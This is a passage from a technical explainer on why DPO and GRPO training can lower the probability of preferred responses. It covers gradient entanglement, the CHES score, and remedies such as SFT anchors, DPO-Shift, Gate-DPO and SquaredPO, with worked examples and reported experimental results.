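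Most of the ranking errors come from the reference model, and DPO rarely corrects them. If the reference model ranks a pair correctly and the margin is positive, the trained model also ranks it correctly, because the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has grown.

Ranking failure and displacement can each occur alone. A chosen response can gain probability and still be less likely than the rejected one if its initial probability was far enough below the rejected one's. Conversely, policy two ranks A above B even though A has lost most of its probability. Displaced chosen responses also often remained more likely than the rejected ones in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

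Ranking accuracy is also an unreliable guide to the quality of what a model writes. In the paper's experiments, it rose and fell with the win rate while the model was close to the reference model. Once the model had moved too far from the reference, the two measures moved in opposite directions.

### Where did the probability go, and is it worse?

When the log-probabilities of chosen responses fall, the developer should generate answers to the same prompts from both the reference model and the trained model. The prompts should include some whose chosen responses fell most in log-probability and some that were not in the training data.

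For many tasks, we can sort answers into kinds that matter, such as refusals and harmful answers, or correct and incorrect solutions. If the share of good answers holds steady or rises, the displacement is benign for that purpose, however much probability the exact chosen responses have lost. Razin and colleagues point out that almost any displacement is catastrophic when only a few responses are correct, and they suggest this as a reason DPO often lowers mathematics scores. But a correct solution can usually be written in many ways, so the final answers are a better test than the log-probability of one solution. Olmo 3's gains in mathematics show that DPO doesn't have to lower those scores.

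Open-ended tasks need a judge to compare answers. Comparing the trained model's answers with the reference model's, as Pipano and colleagues did with summaries, shows whether training helped overall. Comparing them with the chosen responses is a closer test of benign displacement, which requires the responses that gain probability to be as good as the ones that lost it. The two comparisons can give different results, because a model trained on excellent chosen responses might improve on its starting point while moving away from the best answers in its data.

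The number of prompts limits how small a change the developer can detect. With 370 prompts and a refusal rate near 74%, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points. A drop of 41 points is unmistakable, but a drop of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

Sampling can also miss a harmful answer that has become a thousand times more likely but is still rare. A developer can look for such answers by keeping a fixed set of unacceptable responses outside the training pairs and recording their log-probabilities at each checkpoint. If these rise while the log-probabilities of the chosen responses fall, some of the lost probability is moving to unacceptable responses.

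## Finding which pairs cause the loss, and why

The two halves of the DPO gradient change the same parameters, so a step can lower the probability of both responses in a pair. A developer who knows how they interfere can look for the pairs where the interference is worst.

### Independent scores never produce a fall

Suppose a model has a separate adjustable score for every token and makes each token's probability proportional to e^score. As in the four-response example, a DPO step on a pair of one-token responses then moves only the two scores in the pair, so the chosen token always becomes more likely. For a small step,

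change in log π(chosen) ∝ 1 − π(chosen) + π(rejected)

which is never negative. If "No" is chosen over "Never", and the model gives "No" a probability of 0.6, "Never" 0.1 and "Yes" 0.3, the log-probabilities change in proportion to +0.5, −1.5 and −0.5.

The same is true of longer responses if every context (the prompt plus the tokens written so far) has its own set of scores. While the two responses share their opening tokens, their gradient terms cancel. After they diverge, the rejected response's tokens follow contexts that don't occur in the chosen response. A single pair can therefore lower the probability of its own chosen response only through parameters that affect several tokens or several contexts.

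### A worked example with shared parameters

Real language models share parameters in this way. At each step the network turns the context into a hidden state, a list of numbers that is typically thousands long. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length, and the token's score is the dot product of the two, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Every score depends on the same hidden state, so moving it changes them all at once.

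This example uses a model with two-dimensional vectors and the same three answers. The token vectors stay fixed, and only the hidden state moves. The DPO gradient moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, which is (−1, 1) − (−2, 1) = (1, 0).

| Token | Vector | Probability | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−1, 1) | 0.6 | −1 | −0.8 |
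| Never (rejected) | (−2, 1) | 0.1 | −2 | −1.8 |
| Yes | (2, 0.5) | 0.3 | +2 | +2.2 |

Each token's score changes by the dot product of its vector with (1, 0). The average change, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, is −0.2, and subtracting this from each score's change gives the change in that token's log-probability. All these changes are proportional to the step size. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 1, which lowers the loss, but "No" becomes less likely, and "Yes" gains the probability that the other two lose.

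"No" and "Never" have similar vectors, and subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share. "Yes" happens to lie further along the remaining direction than either of them.

The chosen token's probability can also rise before it falls. Suppose the same model starts with probabilities of 0.19 for "No", 0.80 for "Never" and 0.01 for "Yes". Moving the hidden state along (1, 0) first takes probability mainly from "Never", and "No" rises to about 0.29. Once "Never" has little probability left, "Yes" gains from "No" as well. After two units, "No" is at 0.04 and "Yes" is at 0.93. Several of the one-token training runs described earlier had the same rise and fall.

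### Gradient entanglement

The example is a case of a more general rule, which Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call gradient entanglement. Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to all the model's parameters, and g_r the gradient of the rejected response's. After one small DPO step,

change in log π(chosen) ≈ C × (g_c·g_c − g_c·g_r)

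change in log π(rejected) ≈ C × (g_c·g_r − g_r·g_r)

where C is the step size times β × σ(−margin). The chosen response falls whenever g_c·g_r is larger than g_c·g_c, that is, when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected one is longer.

The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the hidden state is the token's vector minus the average vector, which is (−0.2, 0.85) in the example. This gives g_c = (−0.8, 0.15) and g_r = (−1.8, 0.15), so g_c·g_c = 0.6625, g_c·g_r = 1.4625 and g_r·g_r = 3.2625. The differences in the table are therefore g_c·g_c − g_c·g_r = −0.8 and g_c·g_r − g_r·g_r = −1.8.

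The sum of squares in g_c − g_r can't be negative, so the margin never shrinks in a small enough step. But it can grow in any of these ways:

| Size of g_c·g_r | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both g_c·g_c and g_r·g_r | Rises | Falls |
| Between them, with g_r longer | Falls | Falls further |
| Between them, with g_c longer | Rises further | Rises |

When Yuan and colleagues trained on summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities both rose in one run and both fell in another. They often found that the rejected response had the larger gradient, which fits the many reports of both log-probabilities falling. A rise in both is also a problem if training was meant to make the rejected response, such as a dangerous answer, less likely.

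These equations hold for any network and any pair, as long as the step is small. They don't show what makes the gradients of two responses similar. Checking the condition directly requires two full gradients per pair, which takes a lot of compute for a large dataset.

### What makes two responses interfere

Razin and colleagues worked out the interference in terms of vectors the model already computes. Write w_c, w_r and w_z for the vectors of the chosen token, the rejected token and any other token z. For one pair of one-token responses,

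change in log π(chosen) ∝ m − (1 − π(chosen) + π(rejected)) × w_c·w_r − Σ π(z) × w_z·(w_c − w_r)

The sum runs over all the other tokens. The term m is never negative and combines the effects that raise the chosen token's probability. The second term lowers that probability if the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors. The third lowers it if tokens that are already likely lie in the direction from the rejected vector to the chosen one. In the example, m is 1.3, the second term is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the third is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the result is again 1.3 − 1.5 − 0.6 = −0.8.

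That value of m only accounts for changes in the hidden state, h. Training also changes the token vectors, which adds (1 − π(chosen) + π(rejected)) × h·h to m. In the example, this term is half the squared length of h. With these token vectors, the probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 require h to be about (1.79, 12.14), whose squared length is about 151, so the term is about 75. If the token vectors and the hidden state trained at the same rate, "No" would rise. In a real network, the hidden state depends on billions of parameters and may move much further in one step than any token's vector does, so "No" can fall instead.

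Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden state stays fixed and only the token vectors train, a one-token chosen response never loses probability. The drops they measured in their one-token experiments must therefore have involved changes in the hidden state.

A second theorem describes which tokens gain. For any token z other than the two in the pair,

change in log π(z) ∝ w_z·(w_c − w_r) + a constant that is the same for every z

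The tokens that gain the most are those whose vectors align best with w_c − w_r, and that difference may have little to do with the chosen token. In Gemma-2B, the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along the line of "No" and a perpendicular component of length 3.14. The perpendicular component was larger in all six combinations of model and answers measured, though only barely for "Sure" over "Yes" in Llama-3-8B (0.71 against 0.67). Directions among token vectors often correspond to meanings, so a step mostly unrelated to "No" can easily favor "Yes".

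### Longer responses and the CHES score

A response of many tokens has a hidden state at every position, and all the positions share the same token vectors, so the chosen and rejected responses can also interfere through those vectors. When training lowers a token's score in the rejected response, it changes that token's vector, which also changes the token's score wherever else it appears, including in the chosen response.

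Suppose the two responses differ early on and then both continue with the same word. In the chosen response the model gives this word a probability of 0.9, and in the rejected one 0.6, with the rest going to a single alternative. The prediction error at each position is what the model would have needed to add to its probabilities to predict the word with certainty: (0.1, −0.1) in the chosen response and (0.4, −0.4) in the rejected one. If both hidden states have squared length L and their dot product is 0.9L, the change in the word's log-probability in the chosen response, through the token vectors alone, is proportional to

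(0.1, −0.1)·(0.1, −0.1) × L − (0.1, −0.1)·(0.4, −0.4) × 0.9L = 0.02L − 0.072L = −0.052L

The word loses probability in the chosen response because the rejected response contains it too, and with a larger prediction error.

The general theorem adds up such products over all pairs of positions. Let h_k be the hidden state from which the model predicts token k of the chosen response, and h′_j the one from which it predicts token j of the rejected response. Besides the effects of the first token and some terms that only push upward, the change in the chosen response's log-probability contains

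Σ a_kj × h_k·h_j − Σ b_kj × h_k·h′_j

The first sum runs over pairs of positions within the chosen response, and the second over pairs with one position in each response. The coefficients a and b are dot products of prediction errors and lie between −2 and 2. On average, more than 69% of them were positive across the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked.

They then made a bold simplification and set every coefficient to one. Let H_c be the sum of the chosen response's hidden states and H_r the sum of the rejected response's. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

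CHES = H_c·H_r − H_c·H_c

A high score predicts a fall in the chosen response's probability. For example, if H_c = (2, 1) and H_r = (3, 1), the score is 7 − 5 = 2. If H_r = (−1, 2) instead, the score is 0 − 5 = −5. Computing the scores takes one pass of the model over the dataset, with no gradients.

The derivation assumes that training can adjust each context's hidden state as a free parameter, without affecting any other context. In a real network, all the hidden states come from the same weights, so changing one changes the others. The theorems also describe only the change at a given instant under very small steps, not the result of a whole training run, so a score built on these assumptions needed testing.

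### The test on subsets of 512 pairs

Razin and colleagues computed CHES scores for 5,000 pairs sampled at random from UltraFeedback. For each of three models (OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B), they took the 512 pairs with the lowest scores, the 512 with the highest, and 512 around each of the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset for one epoch of DPO, with beta at 0.1, and measured how the average log-probability of that subset's chosen responses changed.

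Ranking the subsets by CHES score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Chosen responses in the highest-scoring subset lost a lot of probability, and those in the lowest-scoring subset gained some. The team reports similar results with IPO in place of DPO, and on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with human comparisons.

They repeated the test with two other measures of similarity. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, adjusted for length. The other was the dot product of the two responses' final hidden states. Neither predicted displacement. In almost every subset selected by these measures, the chosen responses gained probability, and the few decreases were small. At these settings, severe displacement came from a particular group of pairs rather than from preference training in general.

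Part of the CHES score's success could come from length. More than 99% of the dot products between hidden states of the two responses were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer response tends to have a larger sum of hidden states. Suppose every hidden state were the same vector of length one. With 10 tokens in the chosen response and 20 in the rejected one, the score would be 200 − 100 = 100. With the lengths swapped, it would be 200 − 400 = −200. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response. The team didn't compare the score with the difference in length, so we don't know how well a simple token count would have done.

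A version of the score corrects for this by dividing H_c·H_r by the product of the two responses' lengths and H_c·H_c by the square of the chosen response's length, which gives zero in both cases above. On the refusal data, this version tended to score pairs of two refusals, or of two harmful answers, higher than pairs with one of each.

A developer with a suspicious run can rank the dataset by both versions and read the pairs at the top. A more direct but slower check is to take one training step on a single pair, measure the change, and then restore the model. This check misses falls that begin only after several steps.

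### Interference from other pairs

The CHES score judges each pair alone, but a pair can also lose probability because of the rest of the dataset. For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues show that another pair, with prompt x′, changes the chosen token's log-probability on prompt x in proportion to

a × h(x)·h(x′)

where h(x) and h(x′) are the hidden states after the two prompts. The dot products were all positive for the prompts they checked, so the sign depends on a. If the other pair involves different tokens, a is the probability that the model gives, on prompt x, to the other pair's rejected token minus the probability it gives there to the other pair's chosen token.

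Suppose "No" is the chosen answer to x, with the same probabilities as before, and another pair in the data has "Yes" chosen over "Never". Then a = 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so training on that other pair makes "No" less likely on x, even though the two pairs don't contradict each other. It also moves probability on x toward "Yes". The effect is stronger if the pairs do contradict each other. If the chosen token on x′ is "Yes" and the rejected token is "No", then a = −1 + 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.7.

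Each such push is small, but a dataset has thousands of them. This may be why larger datasets tend to make displacement worse, even though a single pair is enough to cause it. Removing the pairs with the highest CHES scores therefore may not remove every cause.

### Pairs that differ in only a few tokens

In a 2024 paper, Pal and colleagues had attributed the drop in the chosen response's probability to pairs with a small edit distance, such as two solutions to a mathematics problem that differ in one number, and had shown in controlled settings that such pairs can cause it. The example with the shared word suggests that this happens because the two responses contain the same tokens in almost the same contexts after the point where they differ, so their hidden states are similar and their prediction errors overlap. Yuan and colleagues also found, in synthetic settings, that the dot product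 of the gradients grew as the responses shared more tokens.

So edit distance can point to a real cause and still fail as a general measure, because two refusals can share hardly any wording and yet have similar hidden states. UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, so even its closest pairs may differ by far more than a few tokens. If they do, the percentile test gives little evidence about datasets of near-copies. A developer whose pairs differ by one edited step should still expect trouble.

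### The stronger pull on the rejected response

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, start from the loss itself. Let x₁ be the chosen response's probability divided by its reference probability, and x₂ the same ratio for the rejected response. They show that

(pull on x₁) / (pull on x₂) = x₂ / x₁

where the pull is the size of the loss's derivative. When training has doubled the chosen response's probability and halved the rejected one's, the pull on the rejected ratio is four times as strong. They conclude that DPO teaches a model what to avoid faster than what to write.

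This can explain a slow rise but not a fall, because the pull on x₁ is always upward. The asymmetry also depends on measuring the pulls in probabilities. They are equal in size in log-probabilities, as the DPO gradient shows, and training adjusts the network's parameters rather than either quantity directly. The paper has no experiments, but it notes informally that the two gradients partly cancel when the two responses are nearly identical, which is the effect called gradient entanglement.

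### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025) studied where the probability goes when training takes it from the rejected response. In the model with independent scores, suppose training only pushes "Never" down. Each other token's score then rises in proportion to its probability, and the log-probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" change in proportion to +0.24, −1.26 and −0.06. "No", which was already the most likely answer, gains, while "Yes" loses a little even though training didn't target it. They called this the squeezing effect and suggested that it causes displacement.

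Razin and colleagues object that in the simple model Ren and Sutherland analyzed, the chosen token's probability can't fall. If "Yes" is chosen over "Never", the squeezing caused by pushing "Never" down lowers the log-probability of "Yes" by 0.06, but the half of the gradient that pushes "Yes" up raises it by 0.86, for a net increase of 0.80.

The offset is less reliable in longer responses. Once the two responses diverge, the push on the rejected one acts in contexts where the chosen half of the gradient has no direct effect, but it can still affect the chosen response's contexts through the shared parameters. Squeezing is therefore compatible with the embedding account. The embedding account explains why the chosen response loses probability, and squeezing describes one place that probability can go.

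Measurements by Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, fit this picture. They trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, and compared log-probabilities before and after:

| Responses | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Chosen | −11.90 |
| Rejected | −26.35 |
| Unrelated | −27.55 |
| Model's likeliest output | +5.85 |

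The chosen responses became about 147,000 times less likely, while the most likely output became about 350 times more likely. The unrelated responses lost slightly more probability than the rejected ones, although none of them was the rejected response in any pair. When Mouiche and Bahi weakened the push on rejected responses that were already improbable, the chosen responses gained a little probability, which suggests that this push caused much of the fall. But these figures come from one small model, and probability could concentrate less in larger ones.

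Gradient entanglement is the most general of these explanations because it follows from the gradient of any loss on a margin. Razin and colleagues' theorems derive the dot product it depends on for a simplified network, and near-identical wording can make that product large. The unequal pull adds little, because it disappears when we measure in log-probabilities.

### The same effect in group-based reinforcement learning

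The interference doesn't require preference pairs. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, samples several responses to one question and gives each a reward, often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one. It then weights each response by

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 6 of 8 responses are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +0.58 and each incorrect one gets −1.73. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct responses and lowers it for every token in the incorrect ones. The weights add up to zero, so a small equal change in the log-probability of all eight responses doesn't improve the objective, much as in a pairwise loss.

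Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for displacement in this setting. They sampled eight responses to each mathematics question and kept the questions with both correct and incorrect answers. For each question they took a single GRPO step, measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct responses, and then reset the model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on contest questions, the correct responses to many questions became less likely. For two Qwen models, many barely gained. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement, which they define as

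log π_after(correct) < log π_before(correct) + ε

for some small ε of zero or more. The definition is broader than the one for DPO, because it includes responses that rise but hardly at all.

To isolate the cause, they repeated the step with the incorrect responses' weights set to zero. On many of the worst-affected questions, the correct responses then gained several times as much as before. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports the same result for most questions in a similar comparison.

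The incorrect responses to the worst-affected questions were often nearly right. One question was how many elements the set of primes below 30 shares with the set of positive odd numbers. An incorrect response listed the primes and described the method correctly, but left 29 out of the final list and answered 8 instead of 9. Another incorrect response had the right answer in the wrong format. GRPO penalizes every token of such a response equally, including the correct steps it shares with the correct responses.

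Deng and colleagues extended the embedding theorem to groups and derived a score like CHES, which adds up the products of hidden states and prediction errors between correct and incorrect responses. They ranked the questions by this score and checked how many of the top ones were also among those with the smallest gains:

| Model | Questions | Overlap in top 10 | By chance | Overlap in top 15 | By chance |
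|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5B | 57 | 50% | 17.5% | 75% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 47 | 60% | 21.3% | 75% | 31.9% |

The score does much better than chance but misses a quarter to a half of the worst-affected questions. It also works for single tokens. In the question about primes, the highest-scoring tokens in the incorrect response included words like "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to the correct reasoning. Removing the penalty on the highest-scoring tokens improved the correct responses' gains on every question, while removing it from the same number of random tokens helped much less.

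A small gain in likelihood isn't always a bad sign, though. On some questions, the correct responses gained less likelihood when the incorrect ones had no weight. When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fully, its average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 19.1 to 41.1 with ordinary GRPO, but only to 39.8 without the incorrect responses, so including them helped overall despite the lost likelihood.

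*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that call a search engine while answering. The search results stay in the context, but training doesn't count them as the model's own tokens. Incorrect responses again lower the probability of correct ones more when the two have similar hidden states, and also when the model gave the incorrect responses a low probability. A token with a probability of 0.05 has a prediction error of 0.95, compared with 0.2 for a token at 0.8, so training against an unlikely mistake has a much larger effect on responses that share its context.

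## Preventing the loss of probability

A developer can counter displacement by changing the preference pairs, how strongly the loss pushes down the rejected response, or the penalty for moving away from the reference model. They can also add a term that keeps the chosen response's probability up, or drop margins and give each response its own target.

### Removing the pairs that interfere

Razin and colleagues ranked their refusal pairs by the length-normalized CHES score, which uses the model's hidden states to estimate how strongly two responses interfere. They then trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on all the pairs had made both chat models refuse much less often than before training, but DPO on the filtered pairs made them refuse more often. Adding an SFT term to the loss on the full dataset also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusals by more, even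 compared with the SFT weight that gave the highest refusal rate of the three the team tried.

Keeping up to 15% of the roughly 370 training pairs, or about 55, worked about as well as the filtered set of about 18. With more pairs, refusal rates fell again. With batches of 32, one pass over 18 pairs is a single update, compared with about twelve for the full dataset, so some of the benefit may come from training less. A run on 18 random pairs would help test this.

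The type of pair also matters. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered refusal rates, and so did training only on pairs of two harmful answers. For safety data, a developer could therefore try a simpler rule first and keep only the pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer.

The scores depend on the model, so a new model needs new scores. The larger drawback is the discarded data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, argue that pairs with similar likelihoods still contain useful comparisons. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the output layer and checks whether each change raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected response. It then combines these yes-or-no results into an update, so it never follows the gradient of a margin on those pairs.

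### Holding the chosen response up

Pal and colleagues, who had traced displacement to pairs with small edits, proposed a penalty that applies only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. Their DPO-Positive loss is

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λβ × max(0, log(π_ref(chosen)/π(chosen))) )

where r is the implicit reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Take the two runs from the earlier monitoring example, which both had a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.127. In run one the chosen response had gained 10 in log-probability, so the penalty is zero and the loss stays at 0.127. In run two it had lost 20. With λ = 5 and β = 0.1, the penalty is 10, the adjusted margin is −8 and the loss is 8.0.

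A more common anchor is the SFT loss itself, added to DPO with a weight α:

loss = DPO loss − α × log π(chosen)/length(chosen)

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used this form in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They sampled worked solutions to school mathematics problems from Llama-2-70B-Chat and paired those that reached the right answer with those that didn't. One round of training raised accuracy on GSM8K from 55.6% to 73.1% with the SFT term, but only to 61.8% without it. SFT on the chosen solutions followed by plain DPO reached 60.3%, so the SFT term has to act during preference training. Mouiche and Bahi found the same in Pythia-410M, where the chosen log-probability fell by 12.2 with extra SFT before DPO and by 11.9 without it.

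*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also reports adding the SFT term, with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop chosen responses from losing probability. Meta left formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response, out of the DPO loss after seeing models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. These tokens occur in both the chosen and rejected responses, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once.

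According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses fell steadily during DPO, even when the chosen responses were of high quality. Long training also raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others. NVIDIA added a weighted SFT term to the loss, then ran a further stage that trained the implicit reward gap to match the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses. When the rejected response is nearly as good as the chosen one, this target gap is small, so the loss pushes the rejected response's probability down less.

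Meta's masking targets a few known tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a significant part of displacement comes from outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply. It adds a regularization term that uses low-likelihood tokens to reshape the reward. With this term, the likelihoods of chosen responses stayed about the same throughout training under both DPO and SimPO, and under SimPO the likelihoods of rejected responses fell much further.

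All these anchors depend on the chosen responses being good. If a weak model wrote the responses, an SFT term teaches the model to write like the weak model, and SFT alone on such responses made models worse in Geng and colleagues' tests. An anchor also protects the probability of one exact wording, so it resists benign displacement as strongly as harmful displacement.

### Weakening the push on the rejected response

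DPO-Shift, from Yang and colleagues, multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − f × r(rejected) )

They compare one step of this loss with one step of DPO. The chosen log-probability ends up higher by an amount proportional to

(1 − f) × g_c·g_r

where g_c and g_r are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A smoothed version of reward accuracy changes by an amount proportional to

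(1 − f) × (g_c·g_r − g_r·g_r)

On UltraFeedback test pairs, with a Llama 3 8B model after SFT, the first quantity was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%. A smaller f therefore usually does more to preserve the chosen response's probability but less to widen the gap between the two responses. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping f fairly close to 1, either fixed or changing linearly during training, and report better results than DPO on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

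How small f has to be depends on the pair. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work this out for any loss on two log-probabilities. Each update has the form

d_c × g_c − d_r × g_r

where d_c is the strength of the upward push on the chosen response and d_r the strength of the downward push on the rejected one. The choice of loss affects only these two numbers. When the gradients overlap (g_c·g_r is positive), a small step keeps the chosen response from falling and the rejected one from rising exactly when

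(g_c·g_r)/(g_c·g_c) ≤ d_c/d_r ≤ (g_r·g_r)/(g_c·g_r)

The probabilities of both responses fall if the ratio is below this range and rise if it is above it. DPO's ratio is always 1, whether or not 1 is in the range.

In the earlier example with "No" chosen over "Never", g_c·g_c was 0.6625, g_c·g_r was 1.4625 and g_r·g_r was 3.2625. The ratio must therefore lie between 2.21 and 2.23, so f must be about 0.45. With f at 0.9, the probability of "No" would still fall. The range is narrow because the two gradients point in almost the same direction. If the rejected gradient were twice as long as the chosen one and the angle between them were 60°, any ratio between 1 and 4 would work.

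Each of the other remedies also amounts to choosing this ratio. The table gives the ratio for run two of the monitoring example, at the start of training and after the log-probability of the chosen response has fallen by 20 and that of the rejected response by 40. The calculations use a rejected response of 60 tokens, a length that matters only for Gate-DPO, and an SFT term that uses the whole log-probability.

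| Loss (β = 0.1) | Ratio at the start | Ratio after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| DPO with SFT term, weight 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Gate-DPO | 1.3 | 7.1 |

The ratio of the SFT push to the DPO push grows as the pair separates, because the DPO push fades and the SFT push doesn't. At a margin of 5 the ratio would be about 16, and both responses may then rise in probability. Chen and colleagues observed this with CPO, a reference-free loss with an SFT term. CPO often went past the upper end of the range.

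Gate-DPO, which Mouiche and Bahi developed, weakens the push only on rejected responses that are already improbable. It replaces f with

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−50 × (s − 0.10)))

where s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. If s is 0.20, g is 0.993 and the loss is almost ordinary DPO. If s is 0.05, g is 0.08. A second version of the gate sets s to the value that the least likely tenth of the tokens fall below, with a much lower threshold.

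The gate also keeps the upward push on the chosen response's probability from becoming too weak. Suppose the chosen log-ratio is 0, the rejected log-ratio is −40 and β is 0.1. DPO's margin is then 4, so its weight has dropped to 0.018. With g at 0.01, the margin in the loss is only 0.04 and the weight is 0.49, so the upward push is 27 times as strong as in DPO. At that point, training resembles SFT on the chosen response.

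Mouiche and Bahi compared several losses on Pythia-410M with Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues:

| Loss | Change in margin | Change in chosen | Change in unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

These margins are in log-probability, not multiplied by beta. DPO-Shift made little difference here, which fits the calculation above if most pairs needed a ratio well over 1. Cal-DPO, which adds fixed targets for the implicit rewards, did almost as well as the gate. Gate-DPO made the chosen responses more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. Plain DPO barely reduced their probability in LLaMA-7B on the dialogues (−0.06), so a developer may find no problem to fix.

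*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), designed for models that take images as well as text, scales the rejected reward by a different rule. It sets a target margin that grows with the lengths of the two responses. The loss is ordinary DPO until the pair reaches that margin, after which the factor on the rejected reward shrinks. For example, the factor is 0.25 when the target is 2, the chosen reward is 0 and the rejected reward is −8. Correct descriptions of an image often occur in both responses, and Huang and colleagues argue that suppressing them makes a model rely on language patterns instead of the image. In their tests on InternVL3 models, ACPO reversed the decline in chosen rewards and generally did better than DPO and its variants on hallucination benchmarks.

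Whether a developer should want the chosen response to rise at all depends on who wrote it. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues built this into *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2025), which offers two losses:

APO-zero = −σ(r(chosen)) + σ(r(rejected))

APO-down = σ(r(chosen)) − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and is meant for chosen responses that are better than the model's own. APO-down is meant for chosen responses that are worse than what the model writes. It is designed to lower their probability while still widening the gap, which suits the weak pairs that Geng and colleagues studied. APO-zero's effect on a response weakens as the response's probability moves away from its reference value in either direction. This limits drift, but it also means that APO-zero does little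 to raise the probability of a chosen response after updates to shared parameters have lowered it a lot.

### Changing the penalty

The KL penalty was supposed to keep the model from moving probability to untested responses. Pipano and colleagues proved that the DPO loss is equally compatible with a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset. Their argument starts from a general penalty,

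β × Σ π_ref(y) × f(t), with t = π(y)/π_ref(y)

where the KL divergence corresponds to f(t) = t log t. At the best policy, the quantity

r(y) − β f′(t)

must be the same for every response to a prompt. Otherwise moving a little probability from one response to another would improve the objective. For a chosen and a rejected response this gives

r(chosen) − r(rejected) = β f′(t_chosen) − β f′(t_rejected)

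and putting the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula produces the loss, which is DPO for the KL divergence.

Now remove the penalty from every response outside the dataset. The condition still holds for the chosen and rejected responses, so the loss doesn't change. But an unseen response now has no penalty to offset its reward, so spare probability flows to the best unseen response, with reward r_max, and the common quantity becomes r_max. For a response in the data,

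f′(t) = (r(y) − r_max)/β

If some unseen response is at least as good as those in the data, the right side is zero or negative. For t log t, this means that t is at most 1/e, the 37% limit described earlier.

Pipano and colleagues therefore looked for a function whose minimum is at t = 1 or above, so that the same argument no longer forces a fall. They chose f(t) = (log t)²/2, which has its minimum at exactly 1. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, is

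loss = −log σ( β × log(t_chosen)/t_chosen − β × log(t_rejected)/t_rejected )

This is DPO with beta divided by t, so the effective beta rises when a response loses probability.

The condition is necessary for avoiding displacement, but Pipano and colleagues don't prove that it is sufficient, and the four-response example gives a reason not to assume so. At β = 0.1, the SquaredPO loss is 0.286 for policy one, which produces the chosen response half the time, and almost zero for policy two, which produces an untested response 90% of the time. The loss is lower for the worse policy because dividing by t makes the rejected response's score drop sharply as its probability falls.

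The protection probably comes from how abruptly SquaredPO stops pushing the rejected response down. Suppose β is 0.01 and the chosen response's log-probability hasn't changed. When the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 4, SquaredPO pushes it down more than 50 times as hard as DPO does, because SquaredPO's score is steep at small t. Once the fall reaches 6, SquaredPO's margin is 24 and its push is less than a millionth of DPO's, while DPO's has barely weakened.

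In the four-epoch experiment on Reddit summaries, chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but by less, and the extreme falls disappeared. Of those that fell in the first epoch, only 4.21% kept falling in each later epoch, whereas under DPO nearly all of them did. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those of the starting model:

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
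| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

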